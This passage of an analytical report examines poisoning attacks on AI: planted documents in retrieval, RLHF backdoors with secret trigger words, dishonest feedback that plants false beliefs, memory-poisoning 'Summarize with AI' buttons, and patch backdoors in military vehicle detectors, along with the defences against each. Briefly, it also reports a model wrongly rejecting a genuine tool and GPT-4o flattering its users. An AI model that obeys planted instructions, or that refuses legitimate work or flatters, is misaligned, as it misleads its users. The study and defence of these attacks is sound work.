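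Planted text is hard to find on the open web. Dong and colleagues note that developers can inspect and repair a curated database in advance, whereas web content changes constantly and is ranked by another company's secret formula. Germain had also invented some hula-hooping traffic police, and Google's AI Overview was still describing their achievements when his interviewer searched for them during the interview. A planted page may stay up for months, even if it is easy to remove, because nobody with the power to remove it has noticed it. Removing it also doesn't help people who have already read an answer based on it.

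### Filters that inspect each document

Many researchers have tried to block planted texts after retrieval but before they reach the model. Kumar and Sahaym re-tested ten such defences on four collections of documents. For six of these defences, the table gives the share of honest documents wrongly blocked and the time taken per question on an ordinary desktop processor.

| Defence | What it blocks | Honest documents blocked | Time per question |
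|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Text with unusually unpredictable wording | 0.3% | 0.50 seconds |
| Duplicate filter | Copies and near-copies | 3.9% | Under 0.001 seconds |
| RAGDefender | Texts that are suspiciously close to one another | 5.7% | 0.02 seconds |
| RAGuard | Texts with uneven wording or an unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.49 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of very similar texts | 24.4% | 0.13 seconds |
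| Contradiction check | Texts outside the largest group that agrees with itself | 42.0% | 7.26 seconds |

The errors matter most where good information is scarce. Suppose only two accurate pages cover a village that Russia falsely claims to have captured. If the contradiction check had an independent 42% chance of blocking each page, it would block both about 18% of the time (0.42 × 0.42), leaving only the propaganda.

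Filters also catch far fewer planted texts than their developers' tests suggest. PoisonedRAG's texts contain the user's exact question, which genuine documents rarely do, so a filter can score well just by detecting the question. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original planted texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of them, but the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A real propaganda article would not usually contain the user's question either.

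At least 8 of the 21 published evaluations examined used planted texts with this quirk. Another five used texts that could be identified by their length or repeated passages. Twelve did not report how many legitimate documents the filter would block at its developers' recommended setting. That figure is needed to judge a filter, because one that blocks every document would also catch every planted text.

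Kumar and Sahaym also tested their own filter. It initially caught every planted medical text, but missed 98.6% of them after the texts were padded to normal length with shuffled words. The filter still ranked most planted texts as more suspicious than honest ones, but its scores had all shifted, so almost every planted text fell below the fixed threshold for blocking. Resetting the threshold so that the filter blocked 5% of honest documents cut the misses to 32.1%. A defender would need fresh examples of the attacker's texts to know that the threshold needed resetting.

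Some simpler measures have modest effects. Zou and colleagues had a model reword each question before searching, so that planted texts no longer matched it exactly. This lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79% in the three databases. Removing identical texts made no difference because GPT-4 had written each planted text separately. Telling the model to be careful about its sources is easy, but Dong and colleagues found that it gave little protection. Chen and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt, based on guidance from the software security group OWASP, that told models to scrutinise and cross-check sources. It reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them.

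### Exclusion lists

A company can also block certain websites from its search results. This takes almost no computing time and reliably keeps those sites out. In GDI's test on Claude, blocking cut the number of answers with excluded sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1, but Claude agreed with the false claims no less often.

New domains are the obvious weakness. If an operator opens one site a week and the list is updated every four weeks, four sites will be unlisted just before each update. That is more than the three pages that worked well in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Defenders can narrow the gap by tracking shared servers, software and registration details, as VIGINUM did with the Pravda network, and by adding new sites to the list automatically. Automation can also wrongly add sites, such as a local newspaper that happens to share a server with a propagandist.

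Updating the list of excluded sites faster does not help when a respectable site repeats the claim. The Cipher Brief describes this pattern in Storm-1516, a Russian operation. A fake witness tells a story in a video, often AI-generated, and minor blogs and Telegram channels spread it in several languages. Less careful Western outlets then repeat it without mentioning its origin. A chatbot that retrieves one of those articles has not used a listed site. Excluding the outlet would also remove its accurate reporting. The *SWARM* study found that mainstream sites carry much of the material supporting Russian propaganda, which suggests that this problem is common.

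Excluding sites can also make answers worse. Someone who asks what Russia's Ministry of Defence has announced needs a source that quotes the ministry. GDI itself accepts that a chatbot may cite a state-directed site if it names the source and adds context. A list of excluded sites is still worthwhile for keeping sanctioned organisations' links out of answers, but it is weak protection against their claims.

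### Weighting sources

A gentler approach keeps doubtful pages but relies on them less. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that the model use a library of lessons from earlier cases to sort search results into those it may use as evidence, those it may use only as a fallback, and those it must ignore. The fallback category is useful in a data void, where a doubtful page may be the only one available and the user is better off knowing that it is doubtful.

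In this design, the model judges a page from its text and the library. An attacker can write a page that looks reliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single page imitating an institution succeeded 14.2% of the time. A site's record over many years is much harder to fake. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* recommends that AI companies rely more on popular and reputable sources, as traditional search engines do, and notes that Yandex appears to write its AI summaries from the top five results of its ordinary search.

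This would have stopped Germain's article if the search had returned anything reputable on the subject. It would also make life harder for a new local newspaper or a witness with a blog, who may be the first to report the truth about the market. Many established publishers have opted out of AI crawling, so systems cannot give their pages more weight. The same study found that AI-generated answers were significantly less likely than ordinary search results to cite websites that block Google's AI crawler.

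### Requiring independent corroboration

Journalists often want a second source before they publish a surprising claim. A chatbot could follow the same rule, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a second source. Requiring three different websites would not have stopped any attack in which Chen and colleagues planted three apparently independent pages. It might have made those attacks more successful, because the chatbot could have presented the claim as confirmed.

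Ferdinand distinguishes the number of documents a system finds from the number of domains, primary sources and independent confirmations. To apply the rule properly, software would have to trace each article back to whoever first made the claim. This is feasible when articles name their source or copy its wording, but very difficult when an operator has written three accounts from scratch and hidden who owns the sites.

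A strict rule would also suppress true reports. If only one reporter has reached the market, a chatbot that requires two sources will say nothing until another arrives. It could instead repeat the report and say that it comes from one unconfirmed source, roughly as Claude did with the Ministry of Defence's claim about Volnoye. This seems the better default for news, though it relies on users noticing the caveat.

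Excessive caution also causes errors outside the news. In a separate test of software add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent system, in 8 of 10 cases where Chen and colleagues had planted nothing. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several planted pages recommended them. An attacker who floods a subject with fakes can therefore also succeed by making a cautious system distrust what is genuine.

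### Answering from each document separately

The most principled defence prevents one document from affecting how the model reads the others. The system has the model answer from each document separately, then combines the answers. Kumar and Sahaym list RobustRAG as one such method, with a certified bound, a mathematical guarantee that holds up to a certain amount of planted material.

A simple majority vote shows where such a guarantee comes from. Suppose that ten honest documents would give eight votes for the right answer, one for a particular wrong answer and one for neither. An attacker who replaces *m* documents can, at worst, take *m* votes from the right answer and give them to the wrong one. The right answer still wins as long as:

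right votes − wrong votes > 2 × *m*

Here the lead is 7, so the right answer still wins with three planted documents (5 votes to 4) but loses with four (4 votes to 5). The guarantee does not depend on recognising the planted documents or on how persuasive they are. A text claiming that "the latest data confirms" something gets one vote like any other, and it can no longer lead the model to disregard the other documents.

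The guarantee no longer holds when few genuine documents answer the question. For example, five of ten results might not answer it, two might say that nobody knows who shelled the market, and three might be planted pages that blame the defenders. The planted answer would then win by three votes to two. PoisonedRAG's standard attack would win outright, because it usually supplied all five of the retrieved documents.

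The method also needs more computation, because the model has to run once for each document and the system then has to combine the results, although it can do the runs in parallel to save time. It also works poorly on questions that need facts from more than one document. If one report gives the direction the shell came from and another gives the position of each army's guns, a model that reads them separately cannot work out who fired.

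## Attacks through user feedback and stored memory

A planted document has to rank high enough to appear in the search results every time someone asks a question. An attacker can avoid this if a chatbot keeps something from its conversations, either because the developer trains it on users' ratings or because it saves notes about each user. The evidence about Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker than people usually assume when they cite it as proof that users can corrupt an AI system this way.

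### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. It posted more than 96,000 tweets, including Holocaust denial and calls for a race war, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. (Hershkovitz gives 16 hours as the time before the abuse appeared, but it began well before the shutdown.)

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less than a day* (2016) reports that Tay would post whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. When Tay declined to comment, the user switched to the command and got the remark. Word of the trick spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

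BuzzFeed News writes that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning, but many of the article's examples use the repeat command, and a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it. In a better example from The Verge, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated that reply, but Tay could have assembled it from the public data that Microsoft used to build it. Tay also called feminism a "cult" and declared "i love feminism now" within 15 hours, which would be odd if users had steadily trained it in one direction.

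*Repeat After Me*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, credits Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, with tracing the command's origin. He argued that it was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, or something similar. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blames a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, but doesn't identify the vulnerability. That description fits a forgotten command at least as well as it fits corrupted learning.

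According to MITRE's case record, which the website PromptRiskDB reproduces, Microsoft's chatbot Tay used its conversations as training data, and attackers exploited this feedback loop. NIST illustrates poisoning with a very similar example, in which someone slips inappropriate language into a chatbot's conversation records. To confirm that Tay was poisoned this way, Microsoft would have to show from its logs that the abuse changed Tay's answers to other people. Without those logs, the case mainly shows how quickly hostile users find a weakness.

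SimSimi, a less famous chatbot, is a better example of corrupted learning because users can teach it replies. Thailand banned it in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians.

### How ratings change a model

The developers of today's chatbots generally collect ratings first and train on them later. In the standard method, the developer fits the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and for two answers, A and B, the scores predict the choice as follows:

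P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of about 1.1 predicts that three people in four will choose A.

Next, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier version. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

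Suppose the model was initially equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and raters preferred A by three to one. With the penalty weight β at 1, the adjusted model gives A three times as often as B. With β at 0.5, it gives A nine times as often, so a weaker penalty makes the model favour A more strongly than the raters did.

Dishonest votes therefore have the most effect where there are few honest ones. Suppose the operator in the market case casts 300 votes on each of two questions. On who fired, the operator votes for an answer that blames the defenders over one that says nobody knows, and only 100 honest users have compared those answers. On who started the war, the operator votes for a false answer, and 100,000 honest users have voted. On both questions, 10% of the honest users prefer the false answer.

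| Question | Honest votes for the false answer | Dishonest votes | False answer's share of all votes | How often the model gives it (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shelled the market? | 10 of 100 | 300 | 77.5% | 92% |
| Who started the war? | 10,000 of 100,000 | 300 | 10.3% | 1.3% |

The operator needs just over 80 votes for a majority on the first question and just over 80,000 on the second.

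A real reward model generalises from all the ratings together instead of keeping a separate count for each question. If honest raters on other subjects reward answers that admit uncertainty, some of that preference may carry over to answers about the market. The dishonest votes may also lower the scores of answers that favour the defenders, even on questions that nobody rated.

### Experiments with dishonest ratings

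*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies how a dishonest annotator might plant a backdoor in a chatbot. The annotator writes requests for harmful material, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can switch off the trained chatbot's refusals.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy in recognising the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44%. Corrupting the chatbot itself took about 5%, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that means 5,000 poisoned ones, a lot for one annotator to contribute unnoticed. The experiment also concerned refusals, so it provides little evidence about whether ratings can plant a belief.

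*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker with only an ordinary user's access could change a model's beliefs. A user can write a prompt and rate the answer but cannot write the answer, so the attacker must first get the chatbot to state the falsehood. The researchers asked the model to flip a coin and reply that a "wag" is an African jungle animal if it landed heads, or that no such species exists if it landed tails. The simulated attacker gave a thumbs-up to the first reply and a thumbs-down to the second.

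The coin matters because ratings can strengthen the false reply only if the model sometimes gives it. If the model always gave it, training would have little left to change. GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, so the trick also works on a much stronger model, though the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the results. They trained small open models with 7 billion parameters and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr.

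In the standard test, 200 of 2,000 ratings were dishonest. The "before" column gives the rate when the model had to choose between a true and a false answer.

| What the ratings promoted | Before | After, choosing between two answers | After, answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Returned to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Returned to its original answers |
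| Insecure computer code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the animal comes from prompts that ended with "What is a Wag?", which helped the model connect the false reply with that question. A model choosing at random between two answers would be wrong half the time, so 51% means the ratings destroyed the model's knowledge without teaching it much of the falsehood. At 65% and 80.7%, the model did favour the false answer.

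However, few people use a chatbot by picking from two prepared answers, and the false claims nearly vanished when the model answered in its own words. They remained rare even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were dishonest. When 5,000 of 10,000 were dishonest, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues assume that enough dishonest ratings would make the false claims as common in the model's own words as in its choices between prepared answers. A state could easily supply 5,000 ratings, which would be enough if only the number matters, but no attacker could supply half the ratings of a service like ChatGPT if the share matters.

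Some evidence suggests that the number of dishonest ratings matters more than their proportion. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But the ordinary ratings came from a general collection of conversations, and presumably hardly any concerned the stock market. The result therefore resembles the market question in the example above, and it does not show that 100 dishonest users could outvote 10,000 honest ones who had rated the same claim.

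The insecure code did appear in free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the careless way of writing that code, so the ratings only had to make it more likely, whereas the other claims had to replace what the model had learned. If they are right, propagandists could more easily use ratings to change which of two familiar accounts of a war a chatbot gives than to introduce a new one.

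The training method also made a large difference. The main tests used KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the false choice appeared in 11% of two-answer tests and 5% of free answers. That 11% is far below the 51% in the main tests, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. Neither method uses a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how the standard method, which does use one, would respond.

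The attack hardly changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

User ratings affect commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and later named a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one likely cause. The users who voted were not attacking the model and had presumably just rewarded answers they enjoyed.

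### False engagement in recommendation and search

Companies that run recommendation systems have dealt with dishonest users for much longer. A video site may recommend a clip because people with similar habits watched it to the end. An operator could set up fifty accounts that watch popular cooking videos and then a clip blaming the defenders for the market. The software would detect that the two audiences overlap and start offering the clip to real cooking fans. If a search engine treats clicks as a sign of quality, an operator can promote a page by having bots search for a phrase and click on that page in the results.

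Hershkovitz counts link farms among the forerunners of data poisoning, along with coordinated forum and social media activity meant to create an appearance of consensus. The comparison is a good one. Fifty fake viewers can greatly change the viewing record of a clip that three real people have seen, but they barely affect the record of one that three million have seen. False votes likewise have more effect on rare questions than on common ones.

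The video site can clean up more easily because it can delete the fifty accounts and recalculate its recommendations without retraining a language model. A chatbot may also repeat a rewarded claim in new sentences that no user has rated, whereas the video site recommends only existing videos.

### Poisoned memory

Many assistants now save notes about a user, such as a preference for short answers or the details of a project, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets a false preference or "fact" into those notes, and the assistant then treats it as if it came from the user.

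Microsoft (2026) found companies using buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" to plant entries in the memory of visitors' AI assistants. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with the request for a summary of the page, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An attacker can also hide the instruction in a document that the assistant reads, or persuade the user to paste it in.

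Applied to the market, the attack could run like this:

1. The propagandists put a summary button on their imitation of a local newspaper.
2. A reader clicks it while looking at a harmless article about the harvest. The assistant writes the summary and saves a note that the newspaper is a reliable source on the town.
3. Weeks later, the reader asks who shelled the market. The assistant searches, and finds the propagandists' article among several others.
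4. Because of the note, the assistant gives that article more weight and reports that the defenders fired.

The note contains no false statement about the shelling, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The reader may not remember the button either.

Poisoned memory differs from poisoned ratings in nearly every practical respect.

| | Poisoned ratings | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | A saved note |
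| Who gets altered answers | Potentially every user of that version | The user whose notes contain it |
| When it starts | After the developer's next update | In the next conversation |
| Who can remove it | The developer | The user, or the company that runs the assistant |

Reaching a million people through stored memory would take a million successful clicks, so the method is poorly suited to mass propaganda. It is promising against a particular journalist or staff officer, because nobody else would see the altered answers and report them.

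Over 60 days, Microsoft identified about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses with something to promote, and one sold security products. Free tools produce the buttons, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The figures count attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier. Its report opens with an invented finance director who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned note. Microsoft adds that this "isn't a thought experiment", and the attempts it found were real, but the report documents no one who lost money.

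Microsoft found the prompts among links in email traffic, so its count misses buttons whose links nobody emailed. It recommends that other organisations search for English words such as "remember" and "trusted". An operator who wrote the prompt in Russian, or asked the assistant to "always prefer" a site, could get past these searches.

### Defences

A developer can limit how many ratings each account submits, but an attacker can still cast 300 votes by using 300 accounts. Requiring a phone number or a payment makes each account more expensive, though a state can afford that more easily than a prankster can. The requirement may also exclude people in the front-line town who are unwilling to identify themselves to a foreign company.

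Robust aggregation combines votes in a way that limits the influence of any one group. For example, a developer could sort voters into ten groups by the date they opened their accounts and use the median group's preference. If the operator opened all 300 accounts in one month, the dishonest votes would dominate one group, and the other nine would still prefer the cautious answer. An operator who opened the accounts gradually over several years would defeat this method. Community Notes uses another rule, which requires agreement between people who usually disagree, but a question with 100 honest votes may not have enough such people.

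In the coin-flip attack, the false answer already appears in the user's prompt, so a developer could counter the attack by discarding ratings of any answer that mostly copies the user's text. Doing so would discard little honest feedback. The operator could respond by publishing the claim on a website, asking a question that makes the chatbot retrieve it, and giving the answer a thumbs-up. Developers would then also have to exclude ratings of answers that rely on doubtful sources.

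Holding feedback for review gives the developer time to notice such patterns. If a question that normally gets three ratings a month suddenly gets 300, someone can check the claim before the ratings reach the model. The developer can also train two versions, with and without the suspect ratings, and compare their answers about the town. This is the most direct test, but it is too expensive to run for every sudden rise in votes, some of which come from honest users rating answers about breaking news. A cheaper policy is to use public ratings only for matters such as tone and length, and leave factual accuracy to reviewers who check sources.

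The obvious safeguard for stored memory is to ask the user before saving an instruction that came from a link or document. Microsoft says its assistants filter known attack patterns, separate the user's instructions from outside content, and let users view and delete saved notes. Separating the two is difficult with the summary button because its prompt arrives in the box where the user normally types. Viewing the notes helps only users who think to look, so an assistant would protect more people if it mentioned a note whenever that note influenced an answer.

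### Whether states have done this

Hershkovitz's four main cases and the 31 companies Microsoft identified include no confirmed state operation that used ratings or memory. Hershkovitz warns that intelligence services could recruit insiders with access to data labelling, but describes no instance of this. The closest thing to evidence is the Social Design Agency's vague plan to "train" six AI platforms, which may have included submitting feedback.

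The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no state has tried. Investigators found the Pravda network because its websites are public, but only the company that runs a chatbot can see who rated its answers, and only that company and the user can see a poisoned note. Outsiders are unlikely to discover such an operation unless AI companies publish what they find, as Microsoft did with the summary buttons.

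## Poisoned data in military systems

Outsiders can see even less of the AI that armies use than of commercial chatbots. The public evidence on data poisoning in military systems comes mostly from experiments on small, improvised datasets and from the stated aims of research programmes. Most of it concerns software that recognises vehicles.

### How military machine learning differs from a public chatbot

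A military vehicle detector may recognise only a handful of categories, whereas a chatbot has to answer questions about almost anything. The army usually runs the detector on a closed network, so nobody can influence it by publishing an article or opening an account. An attacker needs an insider, a break-in, or a foothold in one of the companies that supply the data.

One contractor may collect the images, a second may hire people to label the vehicles in them, and a third may train the model. Someone could alter the data at any of these firms, and the army may receive only the finished model.

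Armies also have few pictures of enemy equipment, especially new equipment. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, says that building military detectors without public datasets or models already trained by others is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. A closed network may therefore contain data or models that an outsider altered before they were brought in. Scarcity also gives each bad picture more weight, since twenty mislabelled pictures are 10% of a collection of 200 but only 0.1% of a collection of 20,000.

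The enemy also controls part of what the sensors see. An article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, points out that armies most want to send robots into enemy-held areas, because they are the riskiest for soldiers. The enemy also has the most freedom to paint, hide or rearrange things there.

### How poison would reach a vehicle detector

Suppose the brigade defending the bridge in the earlier example wants software that finds tanks, military trucks and civilian cars in drone footage. This software is an object detector, which draws a box around each object and assigns it a category. To build it, the developers take a model that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on labelled pictures of vehicles.

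Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, slides for a US military research programme, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a battlefield AI system. Four of them offer ways to poison the brigade's detector:

- **The environment.** The enemy parks oddly painted vehicles where the brigade's drones will film them.
- **The sensor feed.** An intruder corrupts the pictures on their way from the drone to the database.
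- **The database.** An intruder or a dishonest labeller changes stored pictures or their labels.
- **The model.** Someone tampers with the detector itself.

The crudest attack is to label training pictures of tanks as trucks. The detector then learns to call some tanks trucks, whatever they look like. A backdoor is more selective. The attacker adds a small coloured square to some of the tank pictures and labels only those as trucks. If the attack works, the detector still recognises ordinary tanks but reports tanks with the square as trucks, so the enemy can disguise its tanks by painting the square on them.

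An attacker who can alter only the physical scene would struggle to change the labels, because an honest labeller who sees a painted tank will still label it "tank". Changing the labels requires access to the data or to the people who handle it.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss the backdoor. If the brigade tests the detector on 1,000 pictures that don't contain the square, the detector may score as well as one without a backdoor.

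The fault can even raise the detector's test score. Developers often set aside part of their collection for testing, so the test pictures may also be poisoned. If ten of them show tanks with the square, labelled as trucks, and the detector answers "truck" each time, the software counts ten correct answers. To find the fault, someone would have to test the detector on a correctly labelled picture of a tank with that square.

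### The Dutch experiment

Liezenga and colleagues tried this attack on a military dataset they had to build themselves from 1,456 public images, containing 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Buhrii (2023), in *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems*, also had to generate a dataset of armoured vehicles in satellite images before testing a backdoor on it.

The Dutch team adapted BadDet, an existing attack on object detectors. They placed a partly transparent coloured patch in the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, with patches of nine sizes, and tested each detector on clean images and on images with the patch.

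The table gives the range across the nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | F1 score on clean images | Patched images misread as trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
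| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and only when the poisoning had badly damaged the detector. A developer would want to know why the score had fallen from 94 to 71. At a 20% poisoning rate, the drop was small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary data problem, but the patch worked at most one time in ten.

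The patch probably had little effect. The poisoned detectors also misread clean images as trucks, often about as frequently as patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the detectors mostly learned from the wrong labels. Their results for YOLOv10 at the 30% dose support this, since the patch size with the highest success rate also produced the lowest score on clean images. Training another detector on the same wrong labels without any patches would help test this explanation.

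A human check would probably catch this attack as well. Someone who inspects 20 random images has about a 1% chance (0.8 to the power of 20) of seeing no errors if 20% of the labels are wrong, but a 98% chance if 0.1% are wrong.

That smaller amount of poison may be enough for other attacks, since Carlini and colleagues needed far less to make a general image model misread a chosen picture. Liezenga and colleagues note that stealthy attacks on classifiers, some of which leave the labels correct, need far less poison than BadDet, and warn that the danger would be much greater if someone adapted these attacks to object detectors. Their own experiment is evidence that one attack, BadDet, needs a lot of poison, but it used a small set of pictures taken mostly at ground level. They also added the patches digitally, so nobody knows whether paint on a real tank, seen from a drone through dust, would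 have the same effect.

### Finding the poisoned images

Liezenga and colleagues also built a filter, AutoDetect, that screens images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder has learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds roads and vehicles fairly well and strange patterns badly. The filter works as follows:

1. It rebuilds the image and measures the error at every pixel.
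2. It averages the errors within small squares, normally 25 pixels wide.
3. It takes the worst square and compares its error with those in a set of images known to be clean.
4. It flags the image if the error is unusually high.

On the military dataset, AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.941. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best other method tested on the same images scored 0.902. AutoDetect needed 99 clean military images for comparison, few enough for someone to check by hand.

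AutoDetect was almost useless against small patches. With squares 25 pixels wide, it scored 0.503 for 10-pixel patches in a large civilian dataset. Such a patch fills only 16% of a square, so averaging over the square hides it. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a detector well enough to matter, yet a 10-pixel patch gave them their best result at the 30% dose, 39.4%. If the wrong labels caused most of that result, AutoDetect has a different problem, because it looks for patches and would pass a mislabelled picture without one.

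### Language models that summarise intelligence

A language model that summarises intelligence has different weaknesses from a vehicle detector. CBS News (2026) reports that troops at African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco, used Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analysing battlefield data. Several military and industry sources said operators questioned Maven in plain English through Claude, Anthropic's language model. An officer said a decision took three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target in that drill.

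False information could reach a military AI model even on a closed network. A commercial model has learned from the public web, including any propaganda the developer's filters missed. Analysts may also add newspaper articles, social media posts and encyclopaedia entries to the network. An intelligence report that quotes a planted article gives the article's claim a new and more respectable source, and the model may treat three such reports as independent confirmation.

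An army can fill some of the data voids that mislead the public. For example, a staff officer who asks whether Russia holds a village such as Volnoye may have drone footage or a radio report from troops nearby. The army has less of an advantage on subjects its sensors do not cover, such as the loyalties of a local mayor or the condition of a bridge far behind the lines.

A propagandist also cannot query an army's closed system to see whether an article worked. They could test articles on the public version of the same model, but the results would carry over only partly because the army gives its version different documents and instructions.

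CBS News doesn't describe any manipulation of Maven or mention whether the system used open sources in the exercise. The risk is an inference from experiments on public chatbots. Armies may not learn much about it from the main US programme for attacking battlefield AI, because that programme excludes language models.

### DARPA's GARD programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on attacks against AI. DARPA (2019) presented the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), as a response to defences that worked only against specific, known attacks. GARD was meant to find the general causes of AI systems' vulnerability and build defences against whole classes of attack.

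Much of GARD concerned evasion. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said a sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). GARD covered poisoning as well. DARPA (2021) lists it among the threats covered by the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences that GARD researchers helped to develop. The Dutch team took its main patch from this toolbox. The programme also produced Armory, a platform for repeating tests under the same conditions, and a set of photographs of printed patches.

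The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, the year the programme wound down. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. Turek called the defences state of the art, but neither his remarks nor DARPA's programme summary, *GARD*, gives a success rate against poisoning.

### SABER and its tests in the field

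The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays people to attack military systems. Its premise is that nobody knows how well the laboratory attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers usually control all the data and can see inside the model, which an enemy may not be able to do.

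SABER is assembling a "red team" that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. It plans two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the team will try to slow a driverless ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it will try to make an autonomous drone fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The team will work with different amounts of information about its targets, from full access to almost none.

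Bastian, who manages the programme, scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, scaled so that they can be added. The θs are weights that sum to one. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 10. Then P is 0.5 and R is 2. If a better attack slows the vehicle to 5 km/h, P falls to 0.25 and R rises to 2.4. That is a 20% improvement, the programme's standard for the third experiment in each exercise.

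The red team could also raise its score by making the same attack faster or cheaper, so a 20% improvement does not mean 20% more damage. For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides list mission failure as the measure under attack, but using that as P's numerator would lower a successful red team's score. The formula makes sense only if P compares success rates with and without the attack.

DARPA's SABER programme may reveal less about poisoning than its name suggests. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a bidder asks whether the other side will definitely train its system on poisoned data. The agency promises to test poisoned data pipelines but does not guarantee retraining. It limits the programme to systems that classify or perceive things, which excludes language models. It also says that it wants to assess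 weaknesses and is not interested in defence.

DARPA's SABER programme is now under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists it as running from February 2026 to January 2028. BidPulsar, a similar site, lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin, also starting in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If DARPA has kept to its schedule, the first exercise is in progress, but no findings appear to be public as of October 2026. Some may never be released, because SABER is a Secret-level programme and its researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

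### A proposal to poison adversaries' AI

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should use data poisoning itself. The post appeared on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. The views are his own, and the blog does not endorse its contributors' positions.

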